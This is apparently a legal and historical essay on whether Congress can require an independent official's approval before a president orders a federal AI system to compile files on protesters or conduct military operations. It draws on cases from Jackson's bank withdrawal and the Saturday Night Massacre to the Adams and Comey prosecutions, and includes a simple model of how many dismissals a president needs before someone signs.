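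President Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, partly because it restricted troop withdrawals from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea until the defense secretary sent Congress assessments or certifications. He called the restrictions unconstitutional. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, so such a law can pass over a president's objection. But these restrictions were part of a bill that pays the armed forces, which members of both parties badly wanted.

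In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order declaring that the president's and attorney general's opinions on questions of law are controlling for all executive branch employees. Suppose an attorney general refuses the protest order because it is illegal, and the president replies that his own reading of the law governs. The executive order doesn't say whose opinion prevails when they disagree. A statute could make the attorney general's finding controlling, but the administration would probably argue that Congress can't do so.

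*Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution, raises a further difficulty. The Court described decisions about which crimes to investigate and prosecute as belonging exclusively to the executive branch, and it held Trump immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials. A president could argue that compiling files on protesters is an investigation, and that Congress therefore can't make it depend on a subordinate's consent. But for decades Congress has regulated how the government may investigate people, including through the wiretap law, and the decision did not question those statutes.

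These arguments come from lawyers whose client gains from them, but they can matter more than a court's view because many such disputes never reach a judge. The mail contractors in *Kendall* could sue because the Post Office owed them a definite sum. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the Army's collection of information on civilian political activity. The Court dismissed their suit five to four because they claimed that the program discouraged them from speaking but showed no more specific harm. Protest organizers who don't know the government has files on them can't sue, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion will then probably settle the question.

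### Military orders

Congress came close to requiring a second person's approval for military orders in 1867, when it feared that President Andrew Johnson would use the Army to obstruct Reconstruction in the South. The Command of the Army Act made him send every order about military operations through the general of the army, Ulysses Grant. Johnson could not remove Grant, or post him away from Washington, without the Senate's approval. An officer who knowingly obeyed an order sent any other way faced two to twenty years in prison.

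Johnson signed the bill because it also funded the Army, but he protested that it virtually deprived him of his functions as commander in chief. Congress repealed the provision in 1870, before any court had ruled on it. The act gave Grant no right to refuse an order, so it did not require his consent. It did guarantee that someone the president could not easily replace saw each order before the troops did.

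The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund the armed forces and to make rules for governing them. When the president and Congress clash, courts usually turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court held that he had no power to seize them.

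Robert Jackson, by then a justice, wrote a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more than the majority opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will. In that last case, he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't restrict.

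A president who ran an AI system in defiance of an approval statute would be in that weakest position, but he might still win. In 2015 the Court let the executive branch disregard a law on how passports should record births in Jerusalem, because it judged that the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone. The approval rule's defenders have also lost a useful precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, which Sotomayor noted in her *Slaughter* dissent was Jackson's only example of a president losing at the lowest ebb.

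David Barron and Martin Lederman, law professors who later held senior posts in the Office of Legal Counsel, studied Congress's power to limit the president's command in wartime. *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008) shows that Congress has regulated the conduct of war since the founding. The idea that a large area of military decisions is beyond its reach, they found, dates mostly from the last several decades. But they accepted one important exception, that Congress can't take away the president's superintendence of the military, meaning his place at the top of the chain of command.

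That exception creates a strange result. On Barron and Lederman's reasoning, Congress could probably ban the armed forces from using an AI system against civilian networks. A law that allowed such use only if a general agreed would restrict the president less, yet it would be easier to attack because it would put a subordinate's judgment above the president's. Requiring the defense secretary's agreement would raise the same problem, because the secretary is also under the president in the chain of command. The attorney general is outside that chain and would not be exercising command by certifying only that an order is legal.

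In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), law professor Dakota Rudesill argues that Congress has considerable constitutional authority to regulate how presidents command nuclear weapons, despite the common assumption that the subject belongs to the president. His argument would be at least as strong for military AI, where presidents can't point to eighty years of sole authority. But it mainly supports setting limits and procedures, so Congress would still have to show that a subordinate's veto is a procedure rather than a transfer of command.

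Whether Congress can regulate the grid order may depend on who carries it out and where. If a civilian agency cuts off compromised equipment inside the United States, Congress can regulate the action much as it regulates the work of other agencies. If military operators disable the intruders' machines abroad, the president's claim as commander in chief is much stronger, particularly while an attack is in progress. The protest order, which calls for compiling files on American protesters, has no military purpose. A president who gave the job to a military system to get around the rule would have a weak argument that it was part of commanding the armed forces.

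### Members of Congress as approvers

The Union of Concerned Scientists' plan for nuclear orders would probably give the speaker of the House a veto. The Supreme Court has ruled against similar arrangements several times.

Immigration law once let either chamber of Congress veto the attorney general's decision to cancel a deportation. The House used this veto against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court struck down the veto, holding that when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both chambers must pass a measure and present it to the president. It did so even though Congress had adopted nearly 300 such vetoes over fifty years, as Roberts recalled in *Slaughter*.

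In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give the execution of a law to an officer it can remove. The case concerned a budget law under which the comptroller general, who heads Congress's auditing agency, told the president what spending to cut. The president appoints the comptroller general, but only Congress can remove him. Five years later, the Court rejected a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions of the authority running Washington's airports. It reasoned that members of Congress could not hold the board's power if it was executive, and had to use it by passing a law if it was legislative.

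A speaker who could block the protest order would be in the same position as the airport board. Congress as a whole can still give approval by passing legislation. A statute could forbid an AI system to search certain records until Congress passes a joint resolution allowing it, much as a broad guarantee of bank debt now requires one. This works for deciding what a system may do in general, but it would be unworkable for approving orders one at a time.

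Even after *Chadha*, Congress has kept writing clauses into spending laws that require a committee's approval. Presidents call these clauses unconstitutional in signing statements, but agencies often ask the committees informally anyway, because the same committees set their budgets. A president determined to have the protest files would have little reason to follow that practice.

### Four ways to write the rule for the protest order

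The version with the best chance in court would never give the president the power. The statute would forbid anyone to use a federal AI system to compile files on people because of their political activity. It would let the attorney general open a file on someone after finding evidence that the person had committed a specific crime, and bar spending on any other file. *Kendall*, Wirt's opinion and Stack's reading all support this. Even Kagan's presumption would give way if Congress wrote that the finding must be the attorney general's own. The president could pressure the attorney general and dismiss him, but would lose in court unless the justices adopted something like Calabresi and Prakash's theory or extended the 2024 immunity decision a long way.

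Congress could instead let the president order the files, provided that the attorney general concurs. The two statutes would work almost identically in daily use, but this one invites the objection that Obama made in 2009, because it openly makes the president's authority depend on a subordinate. Its defenders would argue that if Congress can ban the files outright, it can lift the ban on whatever condition it likes. That is a good argument, but the Court could answer that Congress, though it may withhold a power, may not give it to the president under his subordinate's supervision.

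Losing in court would also do more harm under this second statute. If a court struck down only the concurrence clause, the remaining law would let the president order the files alone, which is worse than having no law. Congress would need to add that the whole authority ends if a court rejects the condition. The statute that names only the attorney general carries less of this risk, because even without its conditions somebody other than the president would still have to open the file.

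A third option is to require approval from an official whom the president can dismiss only for cause. Before June 2026 this would have looked like a sensible improvement. It now probably fails, because an official who decides whether the executive branch may investigate someone is exercising executive power, and there is no precedent like the early national banks to rely on. If the Court followed its usual practice, it would strike down the protection against dismissal but keep the approval requirement, so the president could immediately fire the official and look for a replacement.

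Giving the veto to the speaker or a congressional committee is the weakest choice. It offers the most independence from the president, but *Chadha*, *Bowsher* and the airport case weigh against it. The president's lawyers could immediately tell the people running the system to ignore a refusal, and the lawyers would very likely be right about the law.

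## What happens when a president dismisses the official who refuses

A president who can't give an official's consent himself can dismiss the official and ask the next one. In the best-documented cases, someone eventually signed, though some took much longer than others and the result didn't always last.

### The third Treasury secretary

The Second Bank of the United States was a largely private bank that held the federal government's money. President Andrew Jackson thought it corrupt, and after winning re-election in 1832 he wanted to withdraw the money before the bank's charter expired in 1836. But the 1816 law that created the bank left that decision to the Treasury secretary. The money had to stay there "unless the Secretary of the Treasury shall at any time otherwise order and direct" (quoted in American Heritage), and a secretary who moved it had to give Congress his reasons.

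Louis McLane, the Treasury secretary, thought the federal deposits were safe in the Bank of the United States, and in March 1833 the House agreed by a large majority. President Jackson made McLane secretary of state and on June 1 gave the Treasury to William Duane, a Philadelphia lawyer who opposed the bank. But Duane also opposed a sudden withdrawal, because he expected it to cause a financial panic and wanted Congress to decide.

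Jackson spent the summer trying to change Duane's mind. He offered to take responsibility for the decision if Duane would carry it out, but according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part 4)* (2026), Duane thought this would make him "a mere cipher in the administration". According to History News Network, Jackson also offered to make him minister to Russia, and in September sent word that Duane must concur or resign. Duane did neither, although he had said in July that he would step aside if they couldn't agree.

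Jackson dismissed him on September 23. Roger Taney, the attorney general, had argued for the withdrawal all along. He took over the Treasury and within days ordered that new federal revenue go to state banks, while the government spent down its remaining deposits in the Bank of the United States.

Jackson never signed the withdrawal order himself, though he later wrote as if he could have. In *Protest of Senate Censure*, he called the Treasury secretary "the mere instrument of the Chief Magistrate" and argued that a president must act when a secretary fails to execute the law. In practice, he acted as if a secretary had to sign, and he needed about half a year and a third secretary to get the signature.

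The Senate censured Jackson on March 28, 1834, by 26 to 20, for assuming power that the Constitution and laws did not give him. The resolution's original text cited his dismissal of Duane and appointment of a successor to move the money. Senators removed that wording near the end of the debate, and Jackson suspected that a majority would not have voted for it. The House, where his supporters were stronger, voted that spring against returning the money to the bank.

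Jackson also waited nine months to send Taney's nomination to the Senate. The Senate then rejected Taney by 28 votes to 18, making him the first cabinet nominee it had formally turned down, according to the U.S. Senate's *First Cabinet Nominee Rejected*. By then Taney had finished what Jackson appointed him to do. Two years later a friendlier Senate confirmed him as chief justice, and in January 1837 senators voted by a five-vote margin to strike the censure from their journal.

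### Saturday, October 20, 1973

Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, became special prosecutor in May 1973 to investigate the Watergate break-in and the White House's part in covering it up. The Senate was then considering Elliot Richardson's nomination as attorney general, and Richardson negotiated Cox's terms with the Judiciary Committee before issuing them as a Justice Department regulation. The regulation let Cox decide for himself whether to contest the president's claims that White House records were privileged, and it allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties."

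In July a former White House aide revealed that President Nixon had been secretly taping his conversations. Cox subpoenaed recordings of nine of them. A trial judge ordered Nixon to give him the tapes to inspect, and on October 12 an appeals court upheld the order. Nixon let his time to appeal to the Supreme Court run out on Friday, October 19. Instead he offered summaries, which Senator John Stennis would check against the tapes, if Cox agreed to ask for no more. Cox refused and explained why at a press conference early on Saturday afternoon.

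Nixon's chief of staff then told Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the White House announced that it had dismissed him. The decision then fell to Robert Bork, the solicitor general, the official who represents the government in the Supreme Court.

Bork dismissed Cox in a two-sentence letter, which Gesell (1973) reproduced in full in *Nader v. Bork*. In the first sentence, Bork cited the Justice Department's succession law and said he had become acting attorney general that day. In the second, he discharged Cox "as instructed by the President". The White House press secretary announced the dismissal to reporters at 8:25 that evening, about four hours after Richardson met with Nixon.

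Unlike Bork, Richardson and Ruckelshaus had promised the Senate that they would protect Cox's independence. Bork also believed that a president was entitled to have Cox dismissed, and he worried that the department would be left without leaders if he resigned too. Richardson and Ruckelshaus encouraged him to stay. Bork was arguably no less principled than they were, but a president can more easily use a successor who hasn't promised to protect the person being dismissed.

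### What the dismissal cost Nixon

Telegrams of protest flooded Washington that weekend, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach the president. Nixon had dismissed Cox to avoid handing over the tapes, but on Tuesday, October 23, three days after the dismissal, his lawyer told the trial judge that Nixon would hand them over.

Bork abolished Cox's office on the same Tuesday, backdating the change to October 21. Less than three weeks later he restored it under a regulation that made one addition to the old one. By then Leon Jaworski, a Texas lawyer, had taken over as special prosecutor, and Cox's staff stayed on.

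The addition barred Nixon from dismissing Jaworski, even for extraordinary improprieties, unless he first found that a "consensus" of eight members of Congress agreed. The eight were the majority and minority leaders of both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two judiciary committees. At least four of them would come from the party opposing the president.

On November 14, Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that Bork had dismissed Cox illegally. Bork's lawyers admitted that he had not dismissed Cox for an extraordinary impropriety, the only ground that the regulation allowed. Gesell held that the regulation had the force of law, so it bound the attorney general who issued it and his successors until they validly revoked it. He found that abolishing and then reviving the office was "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox, and therefore void. He also held that the attorney general's promises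 to the Senate had no legal effect.

The ruling came 25 days after the dismissal and did not reinstate Cox, who had not joined the lawsuit and had returned to Harvard. Gesell also saw no public interest in interrupting Jaworski's work. A court can therefore find a dismissal illegal and still leave the replacement in place. If Bork had been an acting attorney general approving the protest order, the files would have been weeks old by the time a judge ruled.

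Jaworski then subpoenaed recordings of 64 more conversations. Nixon argued that the dispute was internal to the executive branch and that courts should stay out of it. In *United States v. Nixon* (July 1974), the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously, partly because the regulation protecting Jaworski was still in force. The justices acknowledged that the attorney general could in theory repeal it. One of the tapes showed Nixon approving a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation, and he resigned on August 9.

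Nobody tested the consensus clause, because Nixon didn't try to dismiss Jaworski. A statute with the same clause would probably fail today, because the Supreme Court has since refused to let Congress control the removal of an officer who executes the law. The clause was a commitment that Nixon accepted when he was politically weak, and the reaction to the first dismissal probably protected Jaworski at least as much as the clause did.

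Jackson and Nixon did much the same thing and got opposite results. Jackson had just won an election in which the bank was a major issue, the House supported him, and Duane's refusal concerned financial policy. Nixon faced a Congress that the other party controlled, and he had ordered the dismissal of the man investigating him because that man insisted he obey a court order. Many people took the dismissal as evidence of guilt.

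### The Adams case

In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery and taking illegal campaign contributions. On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the Justice Department's acting second-in-command, told them to drop the charges. He wrote that the case was keeping Adams from helping with immigration enforcement, and that the timing of the charges looked political. He did not claim the evidence was weak. President Trump said he hadn't asked for the dismissal.

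Bove wanted the charges dismissed "without prejudice", which would have let the government bring them again later. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney (chief federal prosecutor) in Manhattan, refused. She wrote to the attorney general that the department was in effect trading the charges for political help, and resigned on February 13. Bove, who denied any such trade, moved the case to the department's public corruption section in Washington, where five officials who had supervised that work also resigned. Hagan Scotten, the lead prosecutor in Manhattan, resigned on February 14. He wrote that Bove would eventually find someone who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion.

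Bove found someone to sign that day. He reportedly told the remaining lawyers in the corruption section to choose one of themselves, and a veteran prosecutor agreed, by several accounts to spare his colleagues. By then, at least seven people had resigned in two days.

Bove didn't legally need any of the prosecutors to sign. By statute, the attorney general holds almost all the powers of the department's lawyers and can delegate them, and Bove also signed the motion himself. He apparently wanted a career prosecutor's signature because it would make the motion look more normal. A concurrence rule would have made that signature mandatory, but it would still have delayed the motion only by the four days it took to get one.

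Judge Dale Ho still had to approve the dismissal. He accepted that a court can't force prosecutors to pursue a case, but in April 2025 he dismissed the charges with prejudice, so the government could never revive them or hold them over Adams. He wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain". The resignations helped inform the judge, since Sassoon's letter became public and he drew on it.

### Eastern Virginia

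Erik Siebert, the US attorney in the Eastern District of Virginia, left in September 2025 after his office doubted that there was enough evidence to charge two of President Trump's adversaries, former FBI director James Comey and New York attorney general Letitia James. Trump said he had fired Siebert. Three days later, Attorney General Pam Bondi installed Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide and former lawyer for Trump who had never prosecuted a case. The statute of limitations on Comey's alleged offense was about to expire.

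Halligan obtained an indictment of Comey within the week and one of James in October. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* notes that she appeared alone before both grand juries and that no other prosecutor signed the indictments. Her colleagues' reluctance didn't stop her, but it left both cases dependent on the validity of her appointment.

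On November 24, 2025, Judge Cameron McGowan Currie dismissed both indictments. As JURIST's *Criminal cases against Comey, James dismissed* (2025) explains, the attorney general may appoint an interim US attorney for only 120 days, after which the district's judges choose. That period had ended in May, while Siebert held the job. The government claimed that each new appointment restarted the 120 days. The judge answered that this would let an attorney general appoint one interim prosecutor after another without ever needing the judges or the Senate, according to *United States v. Comey; United States v. James* by States United, an advocacy group that represents former officials supporting the ruling.

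The government appealed, calling the problem a "paperwork mistake", according to Law & Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine'*. It argued that Bondi could have made Halligan a special attorney and sent her to the same grand juries, and had since approved what Halligan did. That is a fair point about the grand jurors, who probably didn't care about Halligan's title. Comey's lawyers answered that nobody can prosecute without lawful authority, even if another title was available. They also pointed out that the department had contradicted its current position when a judge dismissed the classified-documents case against Trump over the special counsel's appointment, according to Law & Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*.

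At argument on September 15, 2026, two of the three appeals judges appeared to agree that the faulty appointment doomed the cases (Foretek, 2026, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*). The press had reported no decision by late November.

The government could in principle have charged Comey and James again, because Currie had dismissed both cases without prejudice. But two grand juries declined to indict James again, according to Axios' *Prosecutors defiant as they appeal Comey, James dismissals* (2025). The time limit for charging Comey had by then expired, and Talking Points Memo's *Comey and James Cases Dismissed Over Halligan's Invalid Appointment* said this might bar new charges. Halligan kept using the title until January 20, 2026, and another judge called this a "charade". The law let the district's judges choose a replacement, but it didn't stop the administration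 from quickly firing that person too.

Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that the top federal prosecutor in northern New York was serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed Letitia James (CBS News, *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*). In November a defendant in a gun case challenged the appointment of the chief prosecutor in western Virginia (Karp 2026, *Western Va.'s Top Federal Prosecutor Latest To Face DQ Bid*).

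Career officials, whom civil service law protects from political dismissal, have had some success in court, but it has come slowly. The Trump administration fired Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor and James Comey's daughter, in July 2025. Judge Jesse Furman ruled the dismissal unlawful on October 26, 2026. According to KSL's *Trump administration's firing of prosecutor Maurene Comey was unlawful, judge rules*, he reinstated her only retroactively and only through December 2025, so that she could collect back pay and qualify for retirement benefits. The Justice Department plans to appeal.

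Comey and James could challenge Halligan's appointment because she had charged them with crimes. Protest organizers who didn't know the government had files on them couldn't challenge the appointment of the attorney general who approved the order, even if that appointment was unlawful.

### Who takes over

Several laws determine who does a dismissed official's job until the Senate confirms a successor. The most general, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, covers most posts that need Senate confirmation. The official's "first assistant", usually the deputy, takes over automatically unless the president chooses someone else. He can choose anyone the Senate has confirmed to another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days of the previous year. In a department as large as Justice, that gives him thousands of candidates.

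An acting official may normally serve for 210 days after the post becomes vacant, or 300 if it was vacant around the start of a new administration. If the president nominates someone, the acting official can stay while the Senate considers the nominee, and for another 210 days if the Senate rejects the nominee. Taney's nine months would have exceeded the basic limit, but he needed only a few days to give the order that mattered. Compiling the protest files would take one night, so the limit wouldn't prevent that either.

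The Act's one strong penalty applies when someone serves unlawfully. Any decision that the law reserves to that office alone then has no legal effect, and nobody can ratify it afterward. The penalty doesn't cover most official decisions, because a superior or a deputy could also have made them. It would cover an attorney general's concurrence if Congress specified that nobody else may give it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers firings, and the courts haven't settled the question. The Act applies when an official "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. The Justice Department has long read this broadly, and in 1998 senators who discussed the bill gave firing as an example of being unable to perform. The narrower reading is that Congress would have listed dismissal alongside death and resignation if it had meant to include it. On the broad reading, a president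 can fire an official and immediately install a replacement of his choice, who can serve for months without Senate approval.

If the Act doesn't cover firings, the president has to rely on whatever succession rules the department has. At the Justice Department, the deputy attorney general comes first, then the associate attorney general, then the solicitor general and the assistant attorneys general in an order that the attorney general sets. These rules apply to any vacancy, including one that a firing creates, and Bork cited them in 1973. Everyone on that list has Senate confirmation, so under the narrow reading the president could choose from about a dozen people instead of thousands, though he could still dismiss them one after another.

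A president can also avoid the question by asking for a resignation. Attorney General Jeff Sessions resigned at Trump's request in November 2018. Trump passed over the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, who was supervising an investigation of Trump's campaign, and chose Sessions's chief of staff, Matthew Whitaker, as acting attorney general. The Senate had not confirmed Whitaker to any post in the department's leadership. The Justice Department defended the choice under the Vacancies Act, and courts that considered it generally agreed.

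The law can also allow a president to replace an official within hours. On January 30, 2017, Sally Yates, who was acting attorney general and had served in the previous administration, told Justice Department lawyers not to defend Trump's order restricting travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. Trump dismissed her that evening. Dana Boente, a federal prosecutor in Virginia, became acting attorney general and withdrew her instruction the same night. Yates's refusal, like Richardson's, was effective for a few hours.

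### How many dismissals a signature takes

Suppose an order needs one official's signature, and each person the president asks will sign with probability *p*, whatever the others did. If the first person refuses, the president dismisses that person and asks a replacement, who is just as likely to sign. The average number of dismissals, *D*, therefore satisfies *D* = (1 − *p*)(1 + *D*), which gives *D* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *k* different officials must all sign, the president repeats this process for each signature, and the average becomes *k*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With *p* = 1/3 and *k* = 3, the average is six dismissals.

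| Chance that each person signs | One signature | Two signatures | Three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 18 | 27 |

The number of dismissals could be far from the average. If three people must sign and each has a one-in-three chance of signing, the president needs three or fewer dismissals about 32 percent of the time and ten or more about 18 percent of the time. The chance that all three sign with no dismissals is 1 in 27.

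Requiring three signatures instead of one triples the average number of dismissals needed to get an order approved. Replacing officials who would sign half the time with officials who would sign one time in ten multiplies it by nine. So the choice of officials matters more than the number of signatures, and the president largely makes that choice.

That is also why the assumption of independence fails. Jackson replaced Duane with the man who had been urging him to move the money. A president can ask candidates what they would do before appointing them, or choose people he already knows are loyal. Suppose the three officials in office each have a one-in-three chance of signing, but each replacement has a nine-in-ten chance. The average number of dismissals then falls from six to about two, because about two of the original three refuse and nearly every replacement signs. Requiring a fourth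 or fifth signature would add less than one dismissal each on average.

One official's refusal can also encourage others to refuse. In the Adams case, Sassoon's resignation and letter gave colleagues a reason and an example, and more people refused than the formula would predict from her decision alone. Dismissals can have the opposite effect, because an official who has just seen two superiors dismissed may decide that resisting is pointless or that somebody has to keep the office running.

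A president will quickly find someone to sign an order that most lawyers think defensible, but each candidate, even a loyalist, may have only a one-in-ten chance of signing one that is plainly criminal. Getting three signatures would then take 27 dismissals on average, which any president would struggle to explain. An approval rule may therefore be more effective against plainly criminal orders than against borderline ones. The protest order could be either, depending on how the president's lawyers describe it.

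We can't reliably estimate *p* from history. Two Treasury secretaries opposed Jackson before Taney signed, two men refused Nixon before Bork signed, and at least seven prosecutors resigned over the Adams case. But people remember these cases because somebody refused. When the first official signs without objecting, the public may never learn that there was anything to refuse, so the famous cases make refusal look more common than it is.

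The formula also treats every dismissal as visible and politically damaging, as Nixon's were. A president who doubts an official will comply can replace them months before giving the order, when the change looks like ordinary turnover, as Jackson did by promoting McLane.

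## When the threat of mass resignation works

Duane, Richardson and Ruckelshaus refused one at a time, so each president could turn to the next person. Twice since 2001, senior officials have instead made it known that they would resign together. Both times the president backed down, even though he could have dismissed all of them without giving a reason.

### Ashcroft's hospital room

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications without court orders, along with other activities that stayed classified for years. He renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and until March 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft certified it "as to form and legality". No law required this certification. The fullest unclassified account of the program is the Intelligence Community Inspectors General's *Unclassified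 Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told the inspectors general that the certification reassured the NSA and the private companies that helped, and that it would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program.

For the first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who advised on whether the program was legal, and the White House decided who else could know about it. Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin took over his advisory role, and Jack Goldsmith became head of the office that October. They found that Yoo had treated FISA as not applying in wartime without mentioning a provision that allows 15 days of interception without a warrant after Congress declares war. That provision implies that the act's limits otherwise apply during a war. Yoo's memoranda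 also did not accurately describe some of the NSA's activities, so they could not serve as a legal basis for those activities.

James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, agreed with these criticisms, and on March 4, 2004, Ashcroft did too. Later that day Ashcroft went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey began acting in his place. The authorization was due to expire on March 11. On March 9 Gonzales asked Goldsmith to support a 30-day extension, after which Ashcroft might be well enough to sign. Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that refusing would risk thousands of lives. Comey still refused to support certain activities unless the White House modified them.

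On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the authorization to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had hurried there first. By Comey's account, Ashcroft listed his legal objections, said they didn't matter because he wasn't the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

Bush signed a new authorization the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. The document stated that the president's power as commander in chief overrode any conflicting law, including FISA. If a statute had required the attorney general's concurrence, Gonzales's signature would not have satisfied it. But Bush's lawyers could have claimed that the same power overrode that statute too.

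Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Ashcroft's chief of staff urged Comey to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. Comey later named five other officials who he believed were ready to resign. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, FBI Director Robert Mueller wrote out a letter withdrawing the FBI from the program. He added that he would have to resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general.

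Mueller never had to deliver the letter. Later that morning Bush talked privately with Comey, who came away believing that the White House staff had not fully told the president about objections they had known of for weeks. Mueller then told Bush that a presidential order alone could not satisfy Mueller's duty to make sure the FBI acted legally. Bush told him to work out the legal problems with Comey and the others involved.

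The officials who objected did not try to block the program in the meantime. Goldsmith advised that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch, and Comey let the FBI keep cooperating. Comey again advised the White House to stop the unsupported activities, and on March 16 Gonzales answered that the president had settled the question. The next day Bush decided to stop those activities and modify others. By then the program had run for six days without the Justice Department's certificate. Compiling the protest files would have taken less time than that.

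The inspectors general did not explain why Bush changed his mind. In his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalled thinking about Nixon's dismissal of Cox. He also expected that a walkout would bring press attention and expose secret programs. His private conversation with Comey may have mattered too, since Comey gave him information that his staff had apparently kept from him.

The change was also limited. In May Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page opinion on the modified program, arguing that Congress had allowed the surveillance of al-Qaeda when it authorized force after September 11. The government kept intercepting international communications on the president's own authority until early 2007. According to later disclosures, the main activity Bush stopped was bulk collection of data about internet messages, which resumed in July 2004 with the surveillance court's approval.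 So the threat to resign put that collection under a court's supervision but didn't end it. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether one objects to bulk collection itself or only to surveillance without a judge's supervision.

### The Oval Office, January 3, 2021

On December 1, 2020, Attorney General William Barr announced that the Justice Department had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the presidential election. He left that month, Jeffrey Rosen became acting attorney general, and Richard Donoghue took on the deputy's duties. On December 27, President Trump told them by phone to "just say the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and Republicans in Congress. Donoghue replied that the evidence did not support the main allegations. Trump mentioned that people were urging him to put a lower-ranking official, Jeffrey Clark, in charge of the department.

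The details come mainly from the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility's *Report and Recommendation of the Board on Professional Responsibility* (2025), issued in a later disciplinary case against Clark. Clark led the environmental division and was acting head of the civil division, and he had played no part in the election investigations. On December 28 he sent Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's leaders for the three of them to sign. It claimed that the department had "identified significant concerns" that might have affected the outcome in several states, and urged Georgia's legislature to meet and, if necessary, choose the state's presidential electors itself. Donoghue answered a little over an hour later that there was "no chance" he would sign.

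On January 2 Clark told the two men that Trump had offered him Rosen's job. He said they could prevent the change by signing the letter. They refused again, and the next day Clark said he would accept the offer. The Senate had confirmed Clark to his environmental post, so the Vacancies Act probably allowed Trump to choose him. The House committee that investigated the January 6 attack later showed that White House telephone logs from that afternoon already listed him as the acting attorney general.

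Donoghue then called the assistant attorneys general who ran the department's divisions and reached all but one. Everyone on the call said they would resign if Clark's plan went ahead. Starting at 6:15 that evening, Trump met with Clark, Rosen, Donoghue and four other officials for about two and a half hours. He began by saying that Rosen clearly wasn't "going to do anything to overturn the election", as Rosen recalled in WITF's *Senate report details Trump’s efforts to use DOJ to overturn election results* (2021).

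Trump asked what he had to lose by letting Clark try. Donoghue told him he would lose every assistant attorney general, all of them people he had chosen himself, and many US attorneys. Steven Engel, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel, said he would resign. So did Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, and Cipollone's deputy, Patrick Philbin, who had been in Ashcroft's hospital room. Cipollone called Clark's letter a "murder-suicide pact", according to PBS's *Senate report details Trump’s effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election*. Engel later testified that he had warned Trump that nobody would read the letter and that people would notice only that he had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks before finding an environmental lawyer to sign it.

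Clark answered that if they had to suffer some resignations, so be it. Trump decided that appointing Clark wasn't worth "the breakage". Clark pleaded with Trump to reconsider, but he refused, and nobody sent the letter.

Most of this account comes from the officials who opposed Clark, and Clark declined a voluntary interview with the Senate committee. But Philbin also testified that Clark was completely sincere and showed unusual courage. A willing replacement may act out of conviction rather than for a promotion. Clark believed he had a duty to act, which made him harder to discourage.

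### The prosecutor in Atlanta

Trump did force out one official that week. Byung Jin Pak, the US attorney in Atlanta, had led the investigation of alleged irregularities in vote counting at the city's State Farm Arena, which the department had concluded were unfounded. Trump considered him a "never-Trumper" and wanted him fired, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Report On Trump’s Attempts To Weaponize DOJ To Overturn 2020 Election*. Donoghue called Pak that night, and Pak resigned on January 4.

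Pak's deputy would normally have taken over. Trump instead picked Bobby Christine, the US attorney in Savannah, who by January 5 was also running the Atlanta office. None of the people who had threatened to resign over Clark resigned over Pak. They had already used their leverage against a much more dangerous appointment, and Pak's departure, two weeks before a new administration, may have looked minor by comparison.

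Trump could replace a single prosecutor in two days, but if he expected his chosen replacement, Christine, to find fraud, he was disappointed. Christine reportedly told his staff within about a week that he had closed the office's two main election cases because there was nothing to them.

### What has happened to Clark since

An official's willingness to sign depends partly on the possible penalties for signing. Clark's case has become a test of one of them, the loss of a law license. The District of Columbia's disciplinary counsel charged him in 2022, and a hearing committee recommended suspending him for two years. On July 31, 2025, a majority of the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility recommended disbarment, while two members preferred a three-year suspension.

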